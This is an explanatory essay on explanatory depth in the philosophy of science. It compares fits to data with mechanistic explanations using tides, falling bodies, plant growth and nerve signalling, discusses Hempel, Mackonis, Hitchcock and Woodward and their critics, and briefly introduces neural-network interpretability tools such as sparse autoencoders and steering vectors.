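# Explanatory depth: when mechanistic explanations of a system's behaviour are better than fits to data

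## Explanations, fits to data and the criteria for ranking them

Explanatory depth is a term from the philosophy of science for how fully an explanation shows what a system's behaviour depends on. It is one of several qualities that can make one explanation better than another, along with the range of facts an explanation covers and how few assumptions it makes. Depth is relevant when researchers choose between a formula that matches the observations and an account of the parts that produce them. Physicists, biologists and economists have long faced that choice, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now face it too.

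### Describing, predicting and explaining

Sailors knew long before Isaac Newton that the tides correlate with the position and phase of the moon. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, uses this case to distinguish prediction from explanation. The sailors could forecast the tides, but nobody could explain how the moon affected the water until Newton's theory of gravity. The forecasts still had great practical value. Liverpool had public tide tables from 1770, and according to Tide and Time, a website on the history of tidal measurement, mariners there had to pay £5 if they did not use them. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, attributed the tables' accuracy to the analysis of four years of a harbour master's observations.

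A log of past water heights describes the tide, and a table of next year's heights predicts it, but neither explains why the water rises twice a day. A description can be true, detailed and well supported without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which describes what a species looks like but not how it came to look that way.

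The gravitational account explains why the tide rises twice a day. The moon's pull weakens with distance, so it draws the ocean on the near side of the Earth more strongly than the Earth's centre, and the centre more strongly than the ocean on the far side. This difference stretches the water into two bulges, and the turning Earth carries each coast through both. This is a mechanistic explanation, meaning an account of how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce its behaviour. The explanandum is the behaviour or fact to be explained, here the twice-daily rise.

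A fit to data is a formula or model whose form or constants someone chose to match observations, with no claim about what produces them. Modern tide tables are partly fits. NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?*, a page by the US ocean and weather agency, gives the formula behind them:

h = H₀ + Σ f·H·cos[a·t + (V₀ + u) − K]

Here h is the height of the water at time t and H₀ is its mean level. The sum usually runs over 37 cosine curves, one for each of the periodic motions of the Earth, moon and sun that most affect the tides. The largest lunar curve peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes, because the moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns and a coast takes an extra 50 minutes to catch up with it. Astronomy gives the speed a of each curve, as well as f and V₀ + u, which adjust the curve to the year and the starting time. The average size H and the lag K of each curve come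 from measurements at the port. Thirty days of data capture most of the cycles, but observing all 37 directly takes a full year.

The better forecast of a tide can come from a different source than the better explanation of it. *Tides and Tidal Currents*, a chapter written for navigators, notes that real tides differ considerably from those of the idealised gravitational theory, because the shape and depth of the basin and the friction of the water also matter. A harbour master who wants to predict next Tuesday's high water should therefore trust constants fitted to local measurements over a calculation from gravity alone.

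The two differ most clearly on what-if questions, which ask how the outcome would have changed if some variable had been different. Suppose the moon had half its mass and stayed at the same distance. The sun's effect on the tides is 46 percent of the moon's, so if the moon's effect counts as 1, the combined effect is 1.46 when the two act along the same line and 0.54 at half moon, when they work against each other. Halving the moon's mass changes these figures to 0.96 and 0.04, so in an idealised ocean the tides at half moon would almost disappear. Someone could get a similar answer from the tide formula by halving the lunar curves, but the reason for halving only those curves comes from the theory of gravity. The formula's constants were fitted only to the port's tides under the moon as it is.

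### The covering-law model

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation did not sharply distinguish explaining an event from predicting it. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with particular conditions. Philosophers call this the covering-law or deductive-nomological model. *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) sets it out as an argument whose premises are laws and statements of conditions, and whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. An astronomer meets the requirements by deducing where Mars will be next month from Newton's laws and the present masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the sun. Understanding is supposed to come from seeing that the event was to be expected, given the laws and the conditions.

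Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, lists Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation. The argument must be valid, at least one law must do essential work in it, and the premises must be true and have empirical content. It turned out to be hard to specify what counts as a law. Suppose no gold sphere has a mass above 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does either. Physics rules out the uranium sphere, since a few kilograms can start a runaway chain reaction, but nothing in physics prevents someone from casting the gold one. Only the generalisation about uranium is a law, and only it supports a conclusion about what would happen if someone tried to make such a sphere. In Salmon's judgement, Hempel and Oppenheim did not find a criterion that separates the two kinds of statement.

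A more damaging difficulty concerns the direction of explanation. A flagpole of height h, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole has a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow. But the same law gives h = s · tan θ, so the pole's height follows just as validly from the shadow, and hardly anyone thinks that the shadow explains the pole. Salmon attributes this asymmetry to the pole causing the shadow and not the reverse.

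This diagnosis can be tested with an intervention, a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but lighting up part of the shadow with a lamp does not change the pole's height. By the same test, a falling barometer does not explain a storm. Pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, because the needle's fall and the storm are both effects of the air pressure.

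The model also cannot rank two successful deductions, because the validity of an argument and the truth of its premises do not come in degrees. If the old sailors had known a strict law linking the moon's position to high water, their deduction of tomorrow's tide would have met every condition that Newton's meets. Irrelevant premises do not count against a deduction either. All table salt that someone has touched with a magic wand dissolves in water, and from this "law" one can validly deduce that a particular hexed sample will dissolve, even though the wand contributes nothing to the dissolving.

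Choosing the hypothesis H that makes the evidence E most probable, with the highest Pr(E|H), cannot always identify the best explanation. Mackonis (2011) points out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that every hypothesis that entails the evidence gives it a probability of exactly 1, yet such hypotheses can differ greatly in how well they explain it.

### Scope, simplicity and depth

Mackonis examines inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The most common criterion for "better" in the literature is coherence with what people already know, but Mackonis finds this circular. Philosophers usually define coherence partly by how well beliefs explain one another, so telling people to choose the most coherent explanation comes close to telling them to choose the best one. Mackonis instead treats coherence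 as another name for explanatory power and derives it from three other virtues, along with consistency with background knowledge.

Scope, which Mackonis calls unification or breadth, is the number n of different kinds of facts that a hypothesis explains. n must exceed the number of assumptions k, because otherwise a large bundle of separate hypotheses would count as unifying. This condition excludes ad hoc hypotheses, which explain only the one awkward fact they were added to explain.

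Simplicity is harder to define. It can mean positing few causes and entities, or being expressible in a short statement with few adjustable constants, and the length of a statement depends on the language it is written in. Even counting assumptions is a disputable measure. Mackonis compares a hypothesis that explains ten kinds of facts with three assumptions to one that explains three kinds with two. The second is simpler by the number of assumptions, k, but the first scores higher, 3.3 to 1.5, by the ratio of kinds of facts to assumptions, n/k. Mackonis thinks most people would intuitively favour the ratio. Because the ratio already measures scope, however, Mackonis assigns it to unification and uses "simplicity" only for k.

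The third virtue is depth. A hypothesis is better if it describes a mechanism behind the explanandum, and better still if it includes a more fundamental mechanism that accounts for the first. Mackonis takes the idea of a more fundamental mechanism from the philosopher Paul Thagard, for whom it describes the parts of the parts and how their changes produce the behaviour one level up. The depth of a hypothesis is the number m of mechanisms stacked in this way. Mackonis gives the example of a missing bicycle. "Somebody stole it" is a good explanation even if nobody knows the thief's motive, but an account that includes the motive is deeper and gives an additional reason to believe the bicycle was stolen.

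The bicycle theft example fits Thagard's definition badly, because a motive is an earlier cause of the theft, whereas the definition concerns what a mechanism consists of. Merely counting levels treats a step back in time the same as a step down into the parts, and gives no rule for where one level ends and the next begins. Other philosophers do not need to count levels, because they measure depth by invariance, the range of changes under which an explanation continues to hold.

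Depth is also a minimum requirement in Mackonis's scheme, since a hypothesis of depth zero explains nothing, however many facts it ties together. An example from the philosopher Marc Lange shows why the requirement is needed. Suppose two products of a particle decay annihilate each other as particle and antiparticle. Learning that one is an electron then makes it certain that the other is a positron, so the annihilation links two observations that might otherwise seem unrelated. But the annihilation happens after the decay and because of what the products are, so it cannot explain why they are an electron and a positron. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, goes further and treats the search for explanations as a goal of its own, which a search for simple or unifying hypotheses cannot replace.

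The same candidate explanations can rank in different orders on the three virtues. Suppose a kitchen lamp has gone dark on a stormy evening. The fridge is silent, the neighbours' windows are dark, and the house's emergency light has not come on. One person suggests that the bulb has burnt out. Another suggests that the storm brought down the power line and that the emergency light's battery was flat. A third says that tungsten evaporated from the filament, and that a thin spot ran hotter than the rest and thinned faster until the filament broke there.

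| Account | Kinds of facts explained (n) | Assumptions (k) | Levels of mechanism (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt-out bulb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power line down, battery flat | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Filament evaporated, overheated and broke | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The burnt-out bulb is the simplest account, the power line has the widest scope, and the filament story is the deepest. Anyone in that kitchen would choose the power line, because the fridge and the neighbours' windows also need explaining. If the lamp alone had failed, the choice would be between the burnt-out bulb and the filament story, which are the same account at two levels of detail. The shorter version is enough for a cook with a spare bulb, but an engineer who wants longer-lasting bulbs needs the filament story. Depth and simplicity conflict here because each further level of mechanism usually brings its own assumptions, so raising m tends to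 raise k. Mackonis does not say how to weigh the virtues against each other, and regards the possibility of conflicting rankings as one reason to doubt that the best explanation must be true.

### What a neural network is, and why people call it opaque

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function g:

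activation = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the constant b stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every sentence or image. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights or more. It turns a stretch of text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word.

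Training sets those weights automatically, starting from random values. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of these steps, the network performs well. Its designers chose the layout of the units, the data and the measure of error, but they did not specify how the finished network gets its answers.

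People call such a system opaque even though anyone with the file of weights can read every number in it. They can also compute the output for any input, change a weight and compute it again, which gives exact predictions and exact answers to many what-if questions. But the calculation grows with the size of the network and is not divided into parts with known functions. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as a programming language and a family of surnames, so its activation has no single meaning. The field that looks for a usable account of the parts is called mechanistic interpretability.

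A feature is a pattern of activations that represents a property of the input or of the model's state, such as the text being in French. Researchers commonly picture the activations at one layer as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a feature as a direction in that space. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In many language models, for example, one component records, at each word, which word came before it. A later component uses these records to find where the current word appeared earlier, and raises the probability of the word that followed it there. Together, the two components allow the model to continue a repeated phrase.

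Because features spread over many units, researchers need a way to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that they train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each list of activations a as a sum of directions dᵢ from a large dictionary, each with a strength fᵢ, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, so that only a few directions are active for any one input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then try to label a direction by naming what the texts that activate it have in common. The dictionary is itself a fit to data, because it is trained to reproduce activations. Testing whether the original network uses a direction in the way its label suggests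 still requires an intervention.

A steering vector is a tool for such interventions. It is a direction v in activation space that a researcher adds or subtracts while the network runs, replacing the activations a with a + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to find a vector for politeness is to average the activations for a set of polite texts and subtract the average for a set of rude ones. If adding this vector makes the model's answers more polite, the researcher has found an internal variable that affects the behaviour. The method does not require any knowledge of the circuits that turn the added direction into polite words.

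## Depth as the range of changes an explanation survives

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, explain in detail how invariance can measure depth. On their account, an explanation is deeper if its generalisation holds under more changes to the system, so that it can be used to answer a wider range of what-if questions. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023), a paper on the philosophy of cosmology, describes this as the standard account of explanatory depth.

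### What counts as an explanation at all

Hitchcock and Woodward write causal explanations in a single form:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Therefore Y = y, where y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The top line gives the actual values of the explanatory variables. The middle line is a generalisation that relates them to the outcome Y. Suppose someone drops a stone from a 100-metre tower and it lands about 4.5 seconds later. The generalisation could be Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², with height h in metres and time t in seconds. Setting h = 100 gives t ≈ 4.5.

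A covering-law explanation has much the same outline, but Hitchcock and Woodward place a different requirement on the middle line. It must be invariant under at least one testing intervention, but it need not be a law of nature and may have exceptions in other systems. A testing intervention changes some X to a value for which the generalisation implies a different Y. Dropping the stone from 50 metres is a testing intervention. Galileo's law implies that the stone would take 3.2 seconds to fall, which it would, so the law passes. A rule that forecasts rain from a falling barometer fails, because it gives the wrong result when someone pushes the needle down by hand.

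Hitchcock and Woodward count only changes to the variables in the generalisation itself, because almost any true generalisation, including the one about the barometer, would still hold if the price of tea in China changed. On their account, a generalisation must pass a threshold to explain anything, and above that threshold depth varies continuously.

### A regression that explains a little

Near the shallow end of the continuum, Hitchcock and Woodward put an equation for the height Y of a particular plant:

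Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

X₁ is the amount of water the plant receives, X₂ is the amount of fertiliser, and U stands for unknown sources of error. A researcher would estimate a₁ and a₂ from measurements, so the equation is a fit to data. Suppose the estimates are 2 centimetres per litre of water and 0.5 centimetres per gram of fertiliser. Suppose also that a plant given 20 litres and 30 grams grew to 58 centimetres. In the equation, water accounts for 40 centimetres of that height, fertiliser for 15 and U for the remaining 3.

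This explains the plant's height only if five more litres would have made the plant about 10 centimetres taller. If so, the equation is above the threshold. But the estimates might come from gardens where the people who watered most also had the best soil. The equation could then predict heights in those gardens very well even if extra water did almost nothing.

Even if the equation passes, it holds for only a narrow range of changes. For 200 litres of water it predicts a plant more than four metres tall, but a real plant would probably drown. Hitchcock and Woodward expect that a theory of the physiological mechanisms of growth would still hold where the straight-line relationship breaks down, and would therefore be a deeper explanation. On their account, describing a system's parts makes an explanation deeper only if the description correctly predicts the effects of more changes.

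### Seven ways to be more invariant

"More changes" can mean several things. Hitchcock and Woodward compare a generalisation G with a rival G′ for the same outcome, and list seven ways in which G′ might be the more invariant:

1. G′ gives more accurate results over the same range of changes. Replacing the 4.9 in Galileo's law with a more precise figure for the place where the stone falls has this effect.
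2. G′ holds over the whole of G's range and beyond it. Newton's laws of motion are accurate only at speeds far below that of light, whereas the corrected laws of special relativity also hold at high speeds.
3. The two ranges overlap only partly, or not at all, but the actual case lies more squarely within that of G′. For example, G might hold only if X decreases, and G′ if X either increases or decreases.
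4. G′ holds for all values close to the actual ones, whereas G holds only at scattered points.
5. G′ depends less on how a change comes about. The plant equation uses the total amount of water, but pouring most of it on the plant on the last day of the season would not have the same effect as spreading it out. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would do better.
6. G′ is less sensitive to background conditions, the circumstances that its variables do not describe.
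7. G′ includes some of G's background conditions as variables, and gives the way the outcome depends on them.

The scattered points in item 4 are easiest to see in a contrived law, such as h + (h − 100)(h − 50) = 4.9t². For drops from 100 and 50 metres the added product is zero, so the formula agrees with Galileo's. For 101 metres it gives 5.6 seconds instead of 4.5, and for 75 metres it has no solution. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such a formula to a broken watch that is right twice a day, and conclude that the formula explains nothing. Because it still holds under one testing intervention, the drop from 50 metres, they suggest a stricter threshold, under which a generalisation must hold under all testing interventions within some neighbourhood of the actual values.

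Item 6 seems to raise the price-of-tea problem again, since it counts a generalisation as deeper if it survives changes in background conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward answer that a generalisation that breaks down when a background condition changes has left out a variable on which the outcome depends. The way to improve it is to add that variable, which is item 7. They call this "perhaps, the most fundamental way" for one explanation to be deeper than another.

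### Galileo's law and Newton's laws

The constant 4.9 in Galileo's law depends on the mass and radius of the Earth, but neither appears in the formula. Newton's second law and his law of gravitation make both explicit. For a fall that is short compared with the planet's radius, and without air resistance, they give:

t = √(2hr² / GM)

M is the planet's mass, r is its radius and G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units. NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* lists the Earth's mass as 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms and its mean radius as 6,371 kilometres. The figures for Mars are 0.642 × 10²⁴ kilograms and about 3,390 kilometres. The table compares the fall times from the two theories. Its last row uses Newton's laws in full, because the formula above applies only to short falls.

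| Fall | Galileo's law | Newton's laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m on Earth | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 100 m on Mars | 4.5 s | 7.3 s |
| 100 m on an Earth with twice the mass and the same radius | 4.5 s | 3.2 s |
| 6,371 km, down to the Earth's surface | 19 min | 35 min |

More careful measurements on Earth would not correct the left-hand column. An experimenter on Mars could drop stones there and obtain a constant of about 1.9, but would have two fits and no explanation of why they differ. Newton's laws explain the difference. Mars has 10.7 percent of the Earth's mass, which by itself would make a fall last about three times as long. It also has only 53 percent of the Earth's radius, which cuts that time nearly in half. Together, these differences make a fall last 1.6 times as long as on Earth.

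Restricting Galileo's law to planets with the Earth's mass and radius would give it fewer exceptions, but as Hitchcock and Woodward point out, the restricted law would contain no information about what happens when the mass or radius changes. They find the same pattern in population genetics. The Hardy-Weinberg law relates the frequencies of genotypes in one generation to the frequencies of individual genes in the one before, but only if mating is random and there is no migration, mutation or natural selection. Geneticists can write more complex equations in which such factors are variables.

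### Why covering more systems is not the same as depth

Newton's laws also cover more systems than Galileo's law, but depth is not just scope. To show this, Hitchcock and Woodward join Galileo's law to the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The combined law applies to both stones and gases, so it has wider scope than either part. But it contains no more information about what affects the stone's fall than Galileo's law alone.

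Galileo's law can be derived from the combined law and, approximately, from Newton's laws. Only the derivation from Newton's laws explains it, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that they could not say why. Hitchcock and Woodward's answer is that Newton's theory shows what the truth of Galileo's law depends on. For example, in Newton's theory, doubling the Earth's mass would change the constant in Galileo's law from 4.9 to 9.8. The combined law doesn't show this kind of dependence, because no change to its variables would make Galileo's law false.

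Their second case compares two circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, the other in a single species of snail. The generalisations about the widespread circuit have far greater scope, but both sets could hold under the same interventions on neural structure. If they do, an explanation of what the rare circuit does is just as deep as one of what the widespread circuit does.

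These cases count against the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, used repeatedly. On this unification account, the widespread circuit should provide the better explanations simply because it occurs in more kinds of animal. Hitchcock and Woodward add the example of the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero everywhere. That generalisation covers the whole universe, but it is unclear whether any intervention that would test it is well defined.

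Kitcher's account also has trouble with degrees of depth. Suppose that Jones, a man, takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Kitcher rejects the pills as an explanation because explaining such cases by sex gives a more unified system of beliefs. But if being less unified than a rival disqualifies an explanation, Galileo's law explained nothing once Newton's laws were available, and Newton's laws explained nothing after Einstein's. If it only makes an explanation shallower, the pills are still a shallow explanation of why Jones is not pregnant. Hitchcock and Woodward avoid this dilemma because their threshold for counting as an explanation does not depend on comparisons with rivals. The pills don't meet it because taking them away from Jones would change nothing. Galileo's law does, and will continue to do so whatever else physicists discover.

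### What a causal history leaves out

The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Explanations can therefore differ in degree, because they can give more or less of that history. An explanation of the plant's height would be improved by information about why the plant received so much water, or about the growth processes that the water set off. The thief's motive improves the explanation in Mackonis's bicycle example in the same way. Hitchcock and Woodward accept this, and describe it as adding information along a vertical line that runs from earlier causes up to the event.

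They find a horizontal dimension missing, namely how the outcome would vary with each cause. In Lewis's original 1973 theory, the basic causal fact is that one event would not have happened without another. For example, the statement that the charge on a long wire caused the electric field near it answers a single what-if question, because it implies only that the field would have been different without that charge. Coulomb's law gives the field's strength as E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant, so doubling the charge doubles the field and doubling the distance halves it.

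Lewis later revised the theory so that a cause is something whose alterations would lead to a range of alterations in the effect, an idea close to invariance. But Hitchcock and Woodward doubt that Lewis would have used the revision to measure depth, because he had denied that covering laws are part of the information that explains an event and might have said the same of invariant generalisations.

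### Conflicts with accuracy and the problem of counting

The seven ways of being more invariant can conflict, and Hitchcock and Woodward concede that "explanatory depth is not one-dimensional". A theory of plant growth could relate height to many more variables than the regression does but predict the heights of watered and fertilised plants less accurately. They see such a conflict in economics, where the older institutional school often described firms and markets accurately but explained little. Modern industrial organisation theory explains more but is less accurate because it leaves out details of particular firms.

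The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends a similar view of physics. Physicists base the law of exponential decay for an unstable isotope directly on experiments. To derive such a law from a fundamental one like Schrödinger's equation, they have to ignore some influences and drop small terms, so the result is often less accurate than the law based on experiments. Hitchcock and Woodward take no position on whether this is true of physics in general, but they agree that accuracy and depth can conflict. They do not say how to weigh one against the other. The conflict arises even within their own list, because accuracy is the first item, although they allow that one might treat it as a separate virtue.

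Counting interventions would not settle such conflicts, because every explanatory generalisation would be invariant under infinitely many of them. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* gives the example of a car's gear stick. If a generalisation about the gears holds when the driver's hand moves the stick in one particular way, it also holds for infinitely many slightly different movements. Ranking explanations by range is safest when one range contains the other, as Newton's contains Galileo's. When two ranges only overlap, Woodward accepts that neither explanation has to be deeper than the other.

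Context can narrow which changes matter. In *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026), the explanatory practice, such as an experimental paradigm or an institutional setting, determines the range of background conditions over which a relationship should be stable. A botanist who studies greenhouse crops can ignore what would happen to them on Mars. The drawback is that botanists with different purposes may rank the same two explanations differently.

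### Is this depth, or just predictive power?

Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, argues that Hitchcock and Woodward have merely renamed predictive power. Two formulas might fit the same 50 observations and correctly predict the result of an intervention that nobody has yet carried out, while only one correctly predicts the result of a second such intervention. Hitchcock and Woodward would call that formula deeper, whereas Marcellesi holds that it has simply made one more correct prediction.

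Marcellesi grants that these are predictions of a special kind, about what would happen under interventions, and this weakens the objection considerably. A barometer can predict storms very well as long as nobody touches the needle, but it can't provide the predictions about interventions that Hitchcock and Woodward require, so their measure is not predictive power in the ordinary sense. The objection is harder to answer for a very large table that lists the correct fall time for every height, planetary mass and radius. The table would give the same answers about falling stones as Newton's laws, so the two would count as equally deep explanations of the fall on Hitchcock and Woodward's account. Anyone who thinks Newton's laws provide more understanding than the table must appeal to something else, such as their simplicity.

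Marcellesi also objects that the threshold can let the hex into an explanation of why hexed salt dissolves. Suppose a variable has the values "hexed salt" and "sand". Replacing one with the other changes whether the sample dissolves, so a generalisation that uses this variable passes a testing intervention, and the explanation includes the hex. Separate variables for the substance and the hex would show that the hex makes no difference, but Marcellesi complains that the account has no rule requiring anyone to choose these better variables.

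Marcellesi also finds a conflict with proportionality, the idea that a good explanation cites a cause no more specific than its effect requires. Suppose a sample of water is frozen in a room at −19.6°C. One generalisation relates the water's state to whether the room is above freezing, and another relates it to the exact temperature. Both imply the same state at every temperature, so they are equally deep on Hitchcock and Woodward's account. A supporter of proportionality would prefer the first, because the water would also have been frozen at −5°C.

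Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* in effect answers this with the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook able to hold 20 pounds. Citing the exact weight seems too specific if "its weighing 32 pounds" is the whole explanation. But in the three-line form, the top line gives the weight and the middle line adds that any picture over 20 pounds falls, so nothing is missing or misleading. Hitchcock even prefers the exact weight, because it also helps determine the shipping cost and whether a person can lift the picture. A variable for "over 20 pounds" would be useful only for that hook.

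In a comment on the same page, Woodward agrees that this form captures the dependence equally well, but thinks the question of how much detail to include remains. Explaining the pressure of a dilute gas, for example, does not require the position of every molecule. Woodward has also revised the definition of proportionality. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, says the new version no longer penalises the finer-grained variable, but is not entirely convinced by the change. The revision removes most of the conflict that Marcellesi describes. A related complaint about the 2003 account remains. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, finds no way for it to rank a high-level explanation above a lower-level one, and Brad Weslake charges that it favours fundamental physics.

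### Imbert's case for leaving things out

Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, objects that the search for invariance can fill an explanation with irrelevant physics. As an example, Imbert compares two explanations of Kepler's second law, which states that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

One explanation of why the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out area at a constant rate uses angular momentum. For a planet of mass m, at position r relative to the sun and with velocity v, the angular momentum is L = m r × v, and the line sweeps out area at the rate |L|/(2m). Newton's second law implies that L changes at the rate r × F, where F is the force on the planet. Gravity acts along the line to the sun, so r × F is zero, and both L and the rate of sweeping stay constant. The same equations also give how the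 rate of sweeping would change if a sideways force acted on the planet.

The other explanation is a geometrical argument of Newton's. Suppose the sun is at S and the planet travels from A to B in a short interval. With no force on it, the planet would travel the same distance in the same direction during the next interval and reach a point c. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal areas, because their bases AB and Bc are equal and lie on one line, and they share the corner S. A pull towards the sun at B shifts the planet's end point from c to a new point C, along a line parallel to SB. The triangle SBC has the same base SB as SBc and the same height, so its area is also the same, whether the pull is strong or weak.

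For Imbert, the geometrical explanation is better because it shows that the law of areas depends only on the direction in which a force changes a planet's motion, not on the amount. Imbert therefore proposes instead to measure an explanation's depth by the range of circumstances in which it shows that the explanandum would still occur. The two measures conflict because adding physics to the premises usually widens the range of what-if questions they can answer but narrows the range of circumstances in which they are true.

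Imbert thinks that Hitchcock and Woodward's measure cannot rank the two explanations, since each covers cases that the other does not. But the extra cases covered by the geometrical argument are worlds in which Newton's second law is false, and it is hard to see what intervention could bring about such a world. If only interventions count, the angular-momentum explanation seems to be deeper on their measure, which strengthens Imbert's complaint. Hitchcock and Woodward could reply that they also allow for non-causal explanations, which answer what-if questions that no intervention could test, such as how the stability of planetary orbits depends on the number of dimensions of space-time. However, they do not extend their measure of depth to such explanations.

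Imbert's measure is not enough on its own either. Any fact is true in every circumstance in which it is true, so by this measure nothing would explain the law of areas better than the law itself. Imbert acknowledges this and offers the measure only as a way to improve something that is already an explanation.

Imbert concludes that Hitchcock and Woodward describe explanations that are useful for control. An engineer who must predict a car's path in many situations wants one formula for all of them, even if it contains more than any single case needs. Someone who hopes to see the green flash, a spot of green light that sometimes appears above the setting sun, would rather know which circumstances make no difference to it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) supports the link with control by modelling a speaker who does not know exactly why a listener has asked about a fact.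 The speaker supposes that the listener wants to change the fact, and scores the listener by the number of background conditions in which an intervention on a chosen variable would change it. Relationships that persist across many conditions score well.

Physicists sometimes rely on an intuition closer to Imbert's. Azhar and Loeb (2019), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, call an explanation deeper when a wider range of parameter values would produce the same or a similar observation. Their example is that space today is very nearly flat. The Big Bang model of the early 1970s accounts for this flatness only if its parameters have very particular values, whereas cosmic inflation, a brief period of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe, does so for a wider range. Their measure also generally falls as a model gains parameters, so it can conflict with Hitchcock and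 Woodward's preference for including background conditions in the equation.

### Breadth, guidance and the value of mechanisms

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, offer a way to make sense of these disagreements by arguing that philosophers have used "stability" for two separate virtues. A generalisation has breadth if it holds in a wide range of background circumstances, and guidance if it specifies the circumstances it needs in order to hold.

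Pregnancy can cause thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot, which can lead to a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis. "Thrombosis causes embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms" because it also holds for smokers who are not pregnant. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" gives more guidance than "high cholesterol causes heart disease" because it specifies the kind of cholesterol that matters, although both are true of the same patients, since high-density cholesterol is largely harmless.

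According to Blanchard and colleagues, Hitchcock and Woodward's account captures only guidance. Turning a background condition into a variable is a gain in guidance. But explanations of a woman's embolism by thrombosis and by pregnancy answer different questions, about what would have happened without the clot and without the pregnancy. Neither explanation answers all the questions the other does, so the account gives no reason to prefer the broader one. The measures of Imbert and of Azhar and Loeb are closer to breadth, since an explanation scores higher on them for showing that the outcome would have occurred anyway.

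Breadth and guidance can conflict. Suppose a treatment usually cures patients with one variant of a gene, but among patients with another variant it cures some and harms others. The claim "the treatment causes recovery" is broader than one restricted to patients with the first variant, because it includes everyone the treatment can help. The narrower claim gives more guidance, and a doctor who mainly wants to avoid harm should prefer it.

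Blanchard and colleagues use the distinction to explain why scientists value mechanisms. Woodward had attributed that value to breadth, because the later steps in a mechanism often hold even when the original cause is absent, as with thrombosis and pregnancy. Blanchard and colleagues think breadth cannot be the whole reason. A nerve cell signals to its neighbour by releasing chemicals that cross a narrow gap and attach to receptors on the other side. The chemicals hardly ever cross the gap unless the first cell has released them, so describing the steps adds almost no breadth. But it does show how the signal can fail, for instance when the channel that controls the release malfunctions or a drug already occupies the receptors. Someone with only a formula fitted to the activity of the two healthy cells would have no reason to expect either failure.

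## How far down an explanation should go

An explanation of how one nerve cell signals to another can continue to lower levels. The channels in the cell's membrane are proteins, proteins are chains of amino acids, and amino acids consist of atoms whose bonds obey quantum mechanics. By Mackonis's count of levels, each step down makes the explanation deeper. Yet neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and few would call their explanations shallow for that reason. If depth comes from connecting a behaviour to its components, it matters what justifies stopping at a particular level and whether going lower always helps.

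### Where a field stops

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to an end state. Entities are things such as cells, proteins and ions, and activities are what those things do, such as binding, bending and diffusing. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, the arrows are the activities. A biologist who cannot name one of them has left a gap in the explanation, so a list of inputs and outputs is not enough.

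Their main example is the rise in voltage when a nerve cell carries a signal. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The membrane contains channels, and part of each channel's protein chain is a helix with evenly spaced positive charges. As the signal spreads along the cell, the inside becomes less negative. This change in voltage repels the positive charges, so the helix turns and opens a pore. Hairpin bends in the protein then move into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium ions. Sodium flows in, partly by diffusion and partly by electrical attraction, and the voltage peaks at about +50 millivolts.

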